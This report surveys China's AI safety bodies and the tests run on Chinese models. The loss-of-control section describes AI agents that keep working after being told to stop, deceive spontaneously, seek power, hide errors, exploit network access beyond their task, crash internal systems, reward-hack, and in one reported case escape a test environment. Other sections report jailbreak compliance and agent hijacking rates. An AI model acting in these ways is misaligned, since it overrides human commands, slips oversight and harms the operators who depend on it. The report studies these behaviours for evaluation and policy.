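TC260's priorities for 2026 are closer to everyday products. They cover agents, guardrails, the grading of AI applications, human-like companions, data protection and a way to measure how mature an organisation's security is. None of the six names biological weapons or loss of control, though the work on agents comes closest. TC260 has published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. According to AI Safety in China, the report also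 recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

The report on agents proposes eight new standards, and TC260 wants to prioritise six of them over the next one to two years. The first will probably be a basic security framework for agents. In outline, a proposal like this becomes a national standard in five steps:

1. TC260 submits the project, and the Standardization Administration approves it.
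2. A drafting group of companies, universities and state institutes writes the text.
3. TC260 publishes the draft for comment.
4. The drafters revise it, and the committee's experts review the result.
5. The Standardization Administration approves the standard and publishes it under a GB/T number.

The process can take a year or more after the first public draft. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* gives the example of a standard on annotating, or labelling, training data. The public draft appeared on 3 April 2024 and China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET's translators had not found a public copy of the final version when they released their snapshot. Foreign experts can comment in the third step, but working group members can take part earlier. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the newsletter, joined WG9 in 2026.

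WG9 is also responsible for proposing an overall plan for AI safety standards. TC260 wrote the existing plan in January 2025 to implement the first version of its framework, but has since revised the framework twice. A new plan would show, before any standard is finished, whether WG9 intends to write tests for frontier risks.

### CNCERT, CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance

CNCERT works under the CAC and deals with attacks and vulnerabilities in systems already in use. After warning about the agent OpenClaw, it wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. It is the natural contact for a foreign partner if an AI agent in either country attacks servers in the other, but the partner may not hear of every such incident. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that Chinese rules from 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity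 incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

CAICT is a large research and testing body under the industry ministry, and AI safety is only part of its work. Since 2024 it has run an AI safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It invited companies to register for the 2026 round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Unlike the CAC's filing, the testing is a service to companies, and CAICT cannot use it to keep a model off the market. CAICT has usually published the results without naming the models.

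CAICT may soon gain more influence over research. It plans to work with another standards institute to write standards for the new ethics reviews, covering how committees should assess risks and what skills reviewers need. It is also considering opening a service centre to carry out reviews for other organisations, so it could both help write the criteria and apply them. One safeguard in the ethics measures bars a centre from conducting both the first review and the expert review of the same project.

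CAICT's reports also help foreign analysts understand official thinking. ChinAI notes that CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety had four authors, who came from CAICT itself, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

The industry ministry guides the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies in which CAICT has a leading role. The alliance organised the safety commitments of 2024 and 2026 and the security tests of cloud providers during the OpenClaw episode. It has no legal power over its members, but it can put a question or a proposed test to many Chinese developers at once.

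### CnAISDA and how it arose

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's self-described counterpart to these institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed account of CnAISDA and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

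A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 some of them signed an international statement on the danger of human extinction from AI, and China took part in the Bletchley summit later that year. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent such an institute. In September the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The network launched publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

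Forming a network made it unnecessary to choose one institution over the others. The network includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the industry ministry, which has done little international work on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry. CCID also offers testing and other services to the military industry, which foreign partners should know before they share technical material with the network as a whole.

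CnAISDA has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a test or issue a standard. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. One of its main supporters, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, said CnAISDA had government support, but it was unclear which department had provided it. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the planning commission.

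The network mainly serves China's relations with other countries. Its name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. At home, its members advise the government, and belonging to the network strengthens their standing. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, is an outside adviser to the State Council. A foreign delegation can therefore reach influential people through CnAISDA, even though it cannot make decisions for the government.

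The launch document proposes the United Nations as the main forum, with the safety institutes sharing good practice, and calls for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. The English version calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. A negotiator who wants an agreement on measurable limits should check that both sides are working from the same text.

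### What CnAISDA has done since

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned at the session about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By presenting frontier risks to a large domestic audience, CnAISDA went a little beyond representing China abroad.

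There is little sign that CnAISDA tests frontier models, although many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight to lead to a body that did. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls CnAISDA more an engagement platform than a supervision system. If Britain's institute proposed a joint test of a Chinese model, CnAISDA could help arrange the meeting, but a member such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory would have to do the testing.

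CnAISDA's members also work with foreign organisations under their own names. Two Tsinghua centres and Concordia AI held a workshop on AI crises with the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups alongside the 2026 Munich Security Conference. AI Safety in China did not list CnAISDA among the hosts.

### Universities, Beijing's institutes and Concordia AI

Tsinghua University has two policy centres that work on AI. The Institute for AI International Governance, led by Xue Lan, recommends rules for China and studies those of other countries, so it is the one to consult about China's planned AI law. The Center for International Security and Strategy, led by Fu Ying, has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, and is the one to consult about military AI. Neither centre can make commitments on the government's behalf.

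Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, runs Tsinghua's College of AI. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about advanced AI. In Shanghai in 2024, he said of such systems that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance functions like a safety institute for the city of Beijing, not the whole country. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs it. The institute appears to test Chinese models and has produced a security audit tool for OpenClaw. Shanghai set up a similar body in July 2024, but Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* found no news of its activity by the end of that year.

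The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a government-backed research centre that evaluates AI models and builds its own, including the Emu series. This gives its researchers practical experience of how models fail, though they have to divide their attention between safety and other work.

Peking University is strongest in alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's behaviour fit human intentions. Yang Yaodong's group there has studied weak-to-strong correction, in which a less capable model helps correct a more capable one. This matters for loss of control because people may one day have to supervise systems they cannot fully check themselves.

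At Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang Min and colleagues developed AutoControl Arena, software that builds test environments for AI agents. Ordinary code runs the files, databases and tools so they behave consistently, while a language model writes the dialogue and other changing content. Testers can then create many realistic situations without programming each one. Fudan also has a governance centre that publishes commentary for a wider audience. One such piece, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), presents the findings of an international group of more than 100 experts.

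Concordia AI is the easiest starting point for most foreigners. It belongs to neither a university nor a ministry, publishes in English and Chinese, tests models and knows most of the people named here. In spring 2026 it expected to add seven employees. China Media Project criticises it as a "well-connected" group that amplifies official promises. Concordia does have these connections, but its newsletter regularly reports official shortcomings. It noted, for instance, that CAICT's published tests had become narrower in 2025.

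### How much research there is

Concordia AI's database contains more than 700 technical papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese authors, released between April 2023 and November 2025, an average of about 22 a month. The pace has increased considerably. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of six papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 for the next six, or roughly 130 in total. If Concordia kept the same criteria, the average after that must have been about 30 a month.

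For the 2024 edition, Concordia counted papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. A preprint is a paper that its authors release before other scientists have reviewed it. The papers had to concern large models or AI models for science. Concordia then sorted them by subject, including these:

- alignment;
- robustness, meaning whether a model withstands attacks and unusual inputs;
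- evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities;
- interpretability, the study of how a model works internally;
- wider protections, such as watermarks and defences against scientific misuse.

Alignment was the largest subject in 2024. Interpretability was one of the smallest, partly because Concordia left out work on smaller models, which much interpretability research uses. By spring 2026 agents had become a major subject. AI Safety in China describes a "flood" of papers on their security, including one from Tianjin University on how to contain an agent's mistake and recover from it.

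Besides small models, the database misses safety work that companies don't publish. Counting papers also gives a minor preprint the same weight as an important discovery. The category "Chinese" is loose, since one of the 11 leading groups in 2024 belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company. Concordia counted a group as leading if one of its members was among the last two or three names, which usually belong to the senior researchers, on at least three papers.

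ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes about 70 papers in the database, roughly one in ten, to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory is a major contributor, but most Chinese research on frontier safety happens elsewhere. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July, with an interactive website where readers can look for more recent groups and subjects.

### How independent are these bodies?

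China Media Project's criticism of Concordia is part of Colville's broader argument in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Party's long-term goals for AI seriously constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists. The constraints seem strongest in funding and weakest in published research on how models behave.

ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle to independent work is a lack of money rather than a lack of concern. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the Communist Party's leadership. A separate law, overseen by public security authorities, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, which found that many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising the same share in China.

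Domestic donors have not filled the gap for AI safety. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education. ChinaTalk's own rough estimate is that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. It is plausible that American researchers have more opportunities as a result. An American graduate with an unfashionable idea about AI risk may find a small nonprofit to fund it, while a Chinese graduate usually has to persuade a university or a state-backed laboratory, where seniority counts for more.

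Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national goals. The leading safety experts also hold official roles. Zhou Bowen runs a state-backed laboratory and chairs WG9, and Zeng Yi sits on a national committee on AI governance. These positions give them influence over policy, but also a reason to avoid opposing it publicly.

The effect on what they say is harder to judge. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, cites articles in the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, as evidence that Zeng and Xue follow official strategy. Xue repeated Party phrases about "people-centered" AI. Zeng recommended Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in an interview, but he also warned that current safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI and called for countries to slow the race towards it. That goes further than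 TC260's framework. A well-placed scientist can apparently make a radical demand in People's Daily if he presents it as support for an official initiative.

The first benchmark results CAICT published, in April 2024, covered topics such as whether models express a desire for power or hostility to humanity. A year later, its quarterly results covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts. Political pressure is one possible reason for the change. Another is that companies volunteer for testing and have a commercial interest in avoiding embarrassing results.

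Research on software vulnerabilities is under clearer state control. Z.AI published a list of vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list from its website and announced that future findings would appear in state databases. Official rules govern how Chinese researchers and companies disclose vulnerabilities, so a foreign partner cannot count on being told about them directly.

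Papers on model behaviour face fewer visible limits. Concordia publishes risk scores for 47 named models, Chinese and foreign, for risks including biological weapons and loss of control. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* observes that Concordia does this openly and without apparent difficulty. Chinese universities also publish studies of agents that hide errors or break rules to finish a task. These bodies have limited independence as institutions, but that is a poor reason to dismiss their technical results, which outsiders can often check by repeating the tests.

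### Whom to approach for what

| Task | Body to approach | Who stands above it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on public AI services | CAC | Party and central government | Reluctant partner for foreign exchange |
| Safety standards | TC260, through WG9 | Standardization Administration | Cannot punish a breach |
| Testing for industry | CAICT | Industry ministry | Companies choose whether to take part |
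| Tests of frontier risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of AI, Concordia AI | State backers for the first two; Concordia is private | Cannot stop a release |
| Technical research | Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities | Education ministry | Little influence over companies |
| Cyber incidents | CNCERT | CAC | May not share what it learns |
| Contact with many companies | AI Industry Alliance | Guided by the industry ministry | No legal power over members |
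| Contact between safety institutes | CnAISDA | Unclear | Speaks for a network that does not run tests itself |
| Unofficial security talks | Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Tsinghua University | Cannot commit the government |

ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* warns that some influential institutions, including the online censorship authorities, are much less suited to international engagement than others. Someone with a proposal for a CAC rule may get further by commenting on a TC260 draft or talking to Xue Lan's institute than by approaching the CAC directly.

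American organisations also have to check their own country's rules. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. Other governments have been freer to deal with Chinese organisations. Britain's institute has contacted them, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

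## What tests of Chinese models have found

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026), whose lead authors work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, ranked DeepSeek's models close to OpenAI's GPT series for safety. A few months earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models, had found a much larger gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a 2025 announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

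Both results can be right. The testers used different DeepSeek models and different questions, and they disagreed about what counts as a failure.

### How to read a test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer, while safeguard tests measure whether it refuses harmful requests. Since refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model, the capability score is the better guide to what a skilled criminal would get from it. The safeguard score still matters for the many people who use the model unmodified.

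Testers also define failure in different ways. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI counts how often a model answers sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but doesn't check whether the answers are correct. For agent hijacking, the use of hidden instructions to take over an agent, it tries 31 published attacks and reports the result of the most effective one for each model. Reporting the average result would give a lower figure for the same model.

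Results from small samples also need to be interpreted cautiously. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required developing an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, and the model never refused. If a model refuses each task independently with probability r, the chance of no refusals in ten tasks is (1 − r)^10, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 26%. GLM-5.2 is therefore unlikely to be a model that usually refuses such work, but it may still refuse occasionally.

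### Harmful answers and harmful tasks

Chinese and American testers have both found that several Chinese models refuse to write harmful text more reliably than they refuse to carry out harmful tasks.

CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the benchmark still covers harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. It now also covers frontier risks, the safety of agents, and safety in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

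CAICT's most detailed published figures are older. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China gives the results by task:

- When testers without expertise asked for attack code in plain language, 32.7% of attempts produced code that worked, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
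- Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

CAISI found a similar split in GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The model refused most of 30 requests with an obviously malicious purpose, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it helped every time in the ten exploit tasks, which weren't framed as malicious. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models.

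This may be partly because much cyber work is dual-use, as CAISI acknowledges. Security engineers develop exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to defenders. Dual use doesn't justify the on-device agents' failure to refuse tasks that CAICT considered malicious.

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, on a benchmark with 20 main categories and 94 narrower ones, ranging from privacy and hate speech to robots, scientific misuse and existential risk. They repeated the tests with five kinds of jailbreak. Nearly all the models did well on ordinary harmful content and in industry settings such as healthcare and finance. They did much worse when they acted as agents, controlled robots, answered scientific questions or dealt with other people in social situations.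 The researchers argue that developers have trained models on the older categories for years, and that models have largely learned to avoid sensitive words without understanding what a user intends.

This weakness also affects American models. Meta's Llama models looked robust when asked directly, but jailbreaks raised their failure rate severalfold or more. The Claude models performed best, and in some tests they failed less often under attack than when asked directly.

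Models that reason at length before answering may be easier to manipulate. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the standard V3.2. According to ChinAI, CAICT reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to test each new version of a model separately.

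Some Chinese models have stronger safeguards than others. In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In 2026, none of the 31 published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American closed ones. The research organisation SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 less favourably. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind on capability but far behind on safety.

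### Tests for loss of control

CAICT's new frontier dimension covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. By April 2026, CAICT had not said when it would test and publish results on all of these. It invited companies to register for testing in June and July of, among other things, coding models, smartphones, development platforms and automated security tools. CAICT planned to issue certificates, so a company could advertise one for smartphone safety even if nobody had tested whether the underlying model deceives people.

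Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the main Chinese attempt to track such dangers over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers worldwide and four areas of risk. For each area, Concordia calculates a risk index that accounts for both a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards.

A combined index is useful for spotting trends but can hide what is changing. For example, a simple index might multiply a model's score for dangerous ability by the share of dangerous requests it answers. A model that scores 40 and answers half the requests gets an index of 20. If its successor scores 80 but answers only a quarter, the index is still 20. The risk may indeed be unchanged if the model is closed, but it has grown if the model is open-weight, because anyone can remove the improved safeguards and keep the doubled ability. It is therefore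 better to look at capability scores separately when comparing open-weight models.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This fits the other results, because developers know how to train models to refuse dangerous questions. Loss of control is harder even to measure, so Concordia uses honesty as one early warning sign. A dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or hide its actions from the people who supervise it. According to Concordia's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, only four models in the 2025 report scored above 80 on an honesty test called MASK, and 30% scored below 50. A low score is a reason for further tests, since a dishonest model might never do anything dangerous. Even a model that scores well could lose track of its instructions.

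Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference. It reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is worrying, but its size is hard to interpret because changes to the testing platform can affect the scores, as can changes in the models. The threshold is Concordia's own and has no legal effect, so no developer had to withdraw a model for crossing it.

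Tong and colleagues studied loss of control in agents more directly. They describe "goal fixation", in which a model continues its task despite a person's command to stop. Models also deceived spontaneously in strategic games, and signs of power-seeking increased disproportionately as the models gained autonomy. Tong and colleagues criticize earlier work, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory's, for concentrating on known dangers.

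Behaviour outside planned tests is harder to assess. Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from a test environment, though Colville found no technical paper from a Chinese laboratory that discloses an escape from a properly secured one. The papers do describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed a company's internal systems. Colville attributes much of this behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking an inevitable result of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal.

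### How far Chinese models lag behind

Foreign governments have mostly tested Chinese models for capability, and often express the result as the time since an American model of similar ability came out. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The comparison used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

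To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability into points, and every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

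The average hides large differences between fields. On a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating software into another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. In its own report, DeepSeek put the model only about two months behind. CAISI attributes the disagreement to the choice of tests, because DeepSeek did about as well as the leading American models on the benchmarks it had selected but worse on others. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some were private, so a developer could not have trained on those.

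The estimates for GLM-5.2 in the table compare its release date with that of the American model CAISI judged most similar.

| Chinese model | Tester | What the test covered | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

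The estimate from the British institute, UK AISI, rests on two kinds of test. One is a set of short tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a specific skill. The other uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The lag in cyber ability had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it appears to have shortened.

A lag in months is a poor measure of how much damage a model could do. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities before Moonshot AI published the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3 did not reach the most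 serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the way the testers had to access the model limited them to a selection of their tests, which made their overall estimate less certain.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development and offensive operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model set a new high for open-weight models on the benchmark.

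### Opposite standards for political answers

A political answer that helps a model pass one country's test can count against it in the other's. In the United States, CAISI measures how often a model repeats what CAISI calls Chinese Communist Party narratives, and counts more repetition as worse. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives as American models did. China's mandatory pre-release assessment treats answers that contradict the Party on national unity as a safety risk.

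CAICT wrote in November 2025 that Chinese and foreign testers use similar techniques, but that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. For example, CAICT worked with Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, to examine the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 produces before it answers. CAICT found sensitive material in 6% of cases and called this a "new type of content security risk".

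The language of the prompts also affects the results. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A foreign company that tested the model only in English would miss most of the censorship.

### Which disagreements come from method, and which from interest

Most of the disagreement over DeepSeek comes from differences in method. CAISI's figure of 94% measures one kind of failure in R1-0528, an older model than the V3.2 in the Beijing ranking. Tong and colleagues combine 20 categories, including ordinary content and industry settings where most models do well, so a model with one serious weakness can still rank highly.

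CAISI's safeguard tests also favour closed models because of what they compare. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested American models as the public receives them, with the companies' extra filters switched on. This comparison is realistic for someone who runs the Chinese model at home, but it does not fairly measure how careful Z.AI is with its own online service. For the capability tests, CAISI had the American models' extra filters switched off, so these models' scores can overstate what ordinary users would get from them.

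The US government's interest in the results is easier to see in their publicity and timing than in the measurements. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results, he said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 relatively resistant to hijacking.

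CAICT has a reason to keep its results anonymous, because it relies on developers to volunteer and anonymity may persuade more of them to take part. But a hospital choosing a coding model can't use the results to identify and avoid the two high-risk ones.

The most credible results run against the tester's likely interest. Concordia and the Beijing institute, which both work in China, found the strongest safeguards in American models. In Concordia's first report, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on its safeguard tests. American testers found that the cyber gap between the two countries had become short.

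Readers' own interests can affect how they interpret test results. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough for the US to slow down. More precise estimates of the lag would not settle that question.

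### What the results imply for Chinese regulation

The tests support the view that Chinese regulation shapes political content. Kimi K2 Thinking scored much higher in Chinese, as one would expect if developers prepare mainly for Chinese officials and users. But Chinese-language training data could explain some of the difference, and CAISI did not compare versions of the model from before and after the filing process.

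The link between weak safeguards and weak regulation is less clear. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks much better than other Chinese models, although its developer works under the same national rules. American developers also largely regulate themselves, as Colville points out, but some of their models had the strongest safeguards. Individual companies' choices evidently matter a great deal. Because Chinese developers have no duties covering frontier risks, officials can't require those with weaker safeguards to catch up.

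Foreign tests of downloaded models also can't show whether a Chinese company complies with the generative AI measures. A copy on an American server lacks the public service's filters, account checks and monitoring. Testers would have to use the mainland service in Chinese to judge compliance.

Chinese developers publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm did not give a comparable figure for American companies, and the Chinese developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

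A before-and-after comparison would be better evidence of what regulation achieves. If China adopts its mandatory standard for agents, testers could give the same malicious tasks to agents released before and after it takes effect, and to foreign agents it doesn't cover. If only the agents that have to comply improved, general technical progress would not easily explain the difference.

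## The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its place in Shanghai and in national policy

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute that builds large AI models, studies how they fail and helps write China's safety standards. Shanghai launched it in 2020. Its director, Zhou Bowen, held senior posts at IBM Research and the online retailer JD.com. He is also a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and founded the AI start-up Frontis.ai.

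The laboratory's best-known products are InternLM, a family of open-weight language models, and InternVL, which handles images as well as text. Its Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI does much of the safety research, often under the label AI45. In July 2025 Zhou announced SafeWork, a set of safety projects that includes a risk framework written with Concordia AI, a method for formally checking code that AI agents write, a training platform, and a model called SafeWork-R1. The platform can train models on about a thousand graphics processors, far more than most university groups have.

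### Developer, tester and standard-setter

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models, and credits its experience of building them. People who train large models work every day with a model's earlier versions, its internal activity and the effects of safety training, none of which are visible to an outsider who can only put questions to the finished model. Developers also know how a test can become worthless, for example when its questions leak into the training data.

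But the laboratory also has an interest in the results of its tests, because it publishes models of its own. Its OpenCompass platform uses hundreds of tests to compare models from many developers. Zhou chairs WG9, the working group that drafts national AI safety standards. If WG9 adopted one of the laboratory's tests as a standard, the laboratory would know that test better than any competitor, and its own models might do well for that reason alone. The laboratory also depends on companies it may have to judge. It built SafeWork-R1 on an Alibaba model and has written a paper with ByteDance on the safety of models used in science.

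Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Without such powers, a biased evaluation would do less harm, but a developer with a dangerous model could decline to be tested. The best protection against bias is that the laboratory publishes many of its models and test sets, so others can repeat the work.

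The work seems less clearly divided between Shanghai and Beijing than Triolo suggests. Triolo sees Shanghai as building the technical tools for testing and Beijing as deciding which risks matter, but the Shanghai laboratory co-wrote a framework with its own red lines, and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing built the large benchmark on which DeepSeek ranked close to OpenAI.

The laboratory has no legal powers, so it influences national policy through people and ideas. Concordia AI reports that at the 2025 World AI Conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre under the planning commission, praised one of those ideas, the AI-45° Law, as a leading Chinese example of thinking on frontier safety.

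### The AI-45° Law

Zhou first presented the law at the 2024 conference, and *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) set it out that December. Under the law, a model's safety should improve at the same rate as its capability. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer's successive models would then lie along a line rising at 45 degrees. The paper argues that current models fall well below this line because safety research has lagged behind.

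The red lines are in the lower right of the chart, where a model is highly capable but not very safe, and the yellow line comes before them as a warning. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper from the laboratory, adds that brief departures from the diagonal are tolerable, but that staying below it for long raises the risk of catastrophe and rising above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

Yang and colleagues also sort safety methods into three layers. The first trains a model to imitate good behaviour. The second lets people inspect and correct its reasoning, and the third has the model reflect on what would have happened if it had acted differently. They expect more autonomous systems to need more of the third layer.

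Despite its name, this is a recommendation about how AI should develop. An observation cannot refute it, but a test could show whether a developer follows it. For that, both axes need units, because the angle of a line depends on the scales. If ΔS is the gain in safety and ΔC the gain in capability, then:

angle = arctan(ΔS / ΔC)

A developer could change the angle by choosing a different test, as the laboratory's own figures show. The laboratory reports average gains for SafeWork-R1 of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on general ability. If both are relative gains, the model's angle was about 74°. On its tests of human values, the average rose by 30% from the baseline, which gives about 66°, eight degrees less. Neither angle breaks the law, since a model that starts below the diagonal has to climb at more than 45° to reach it.

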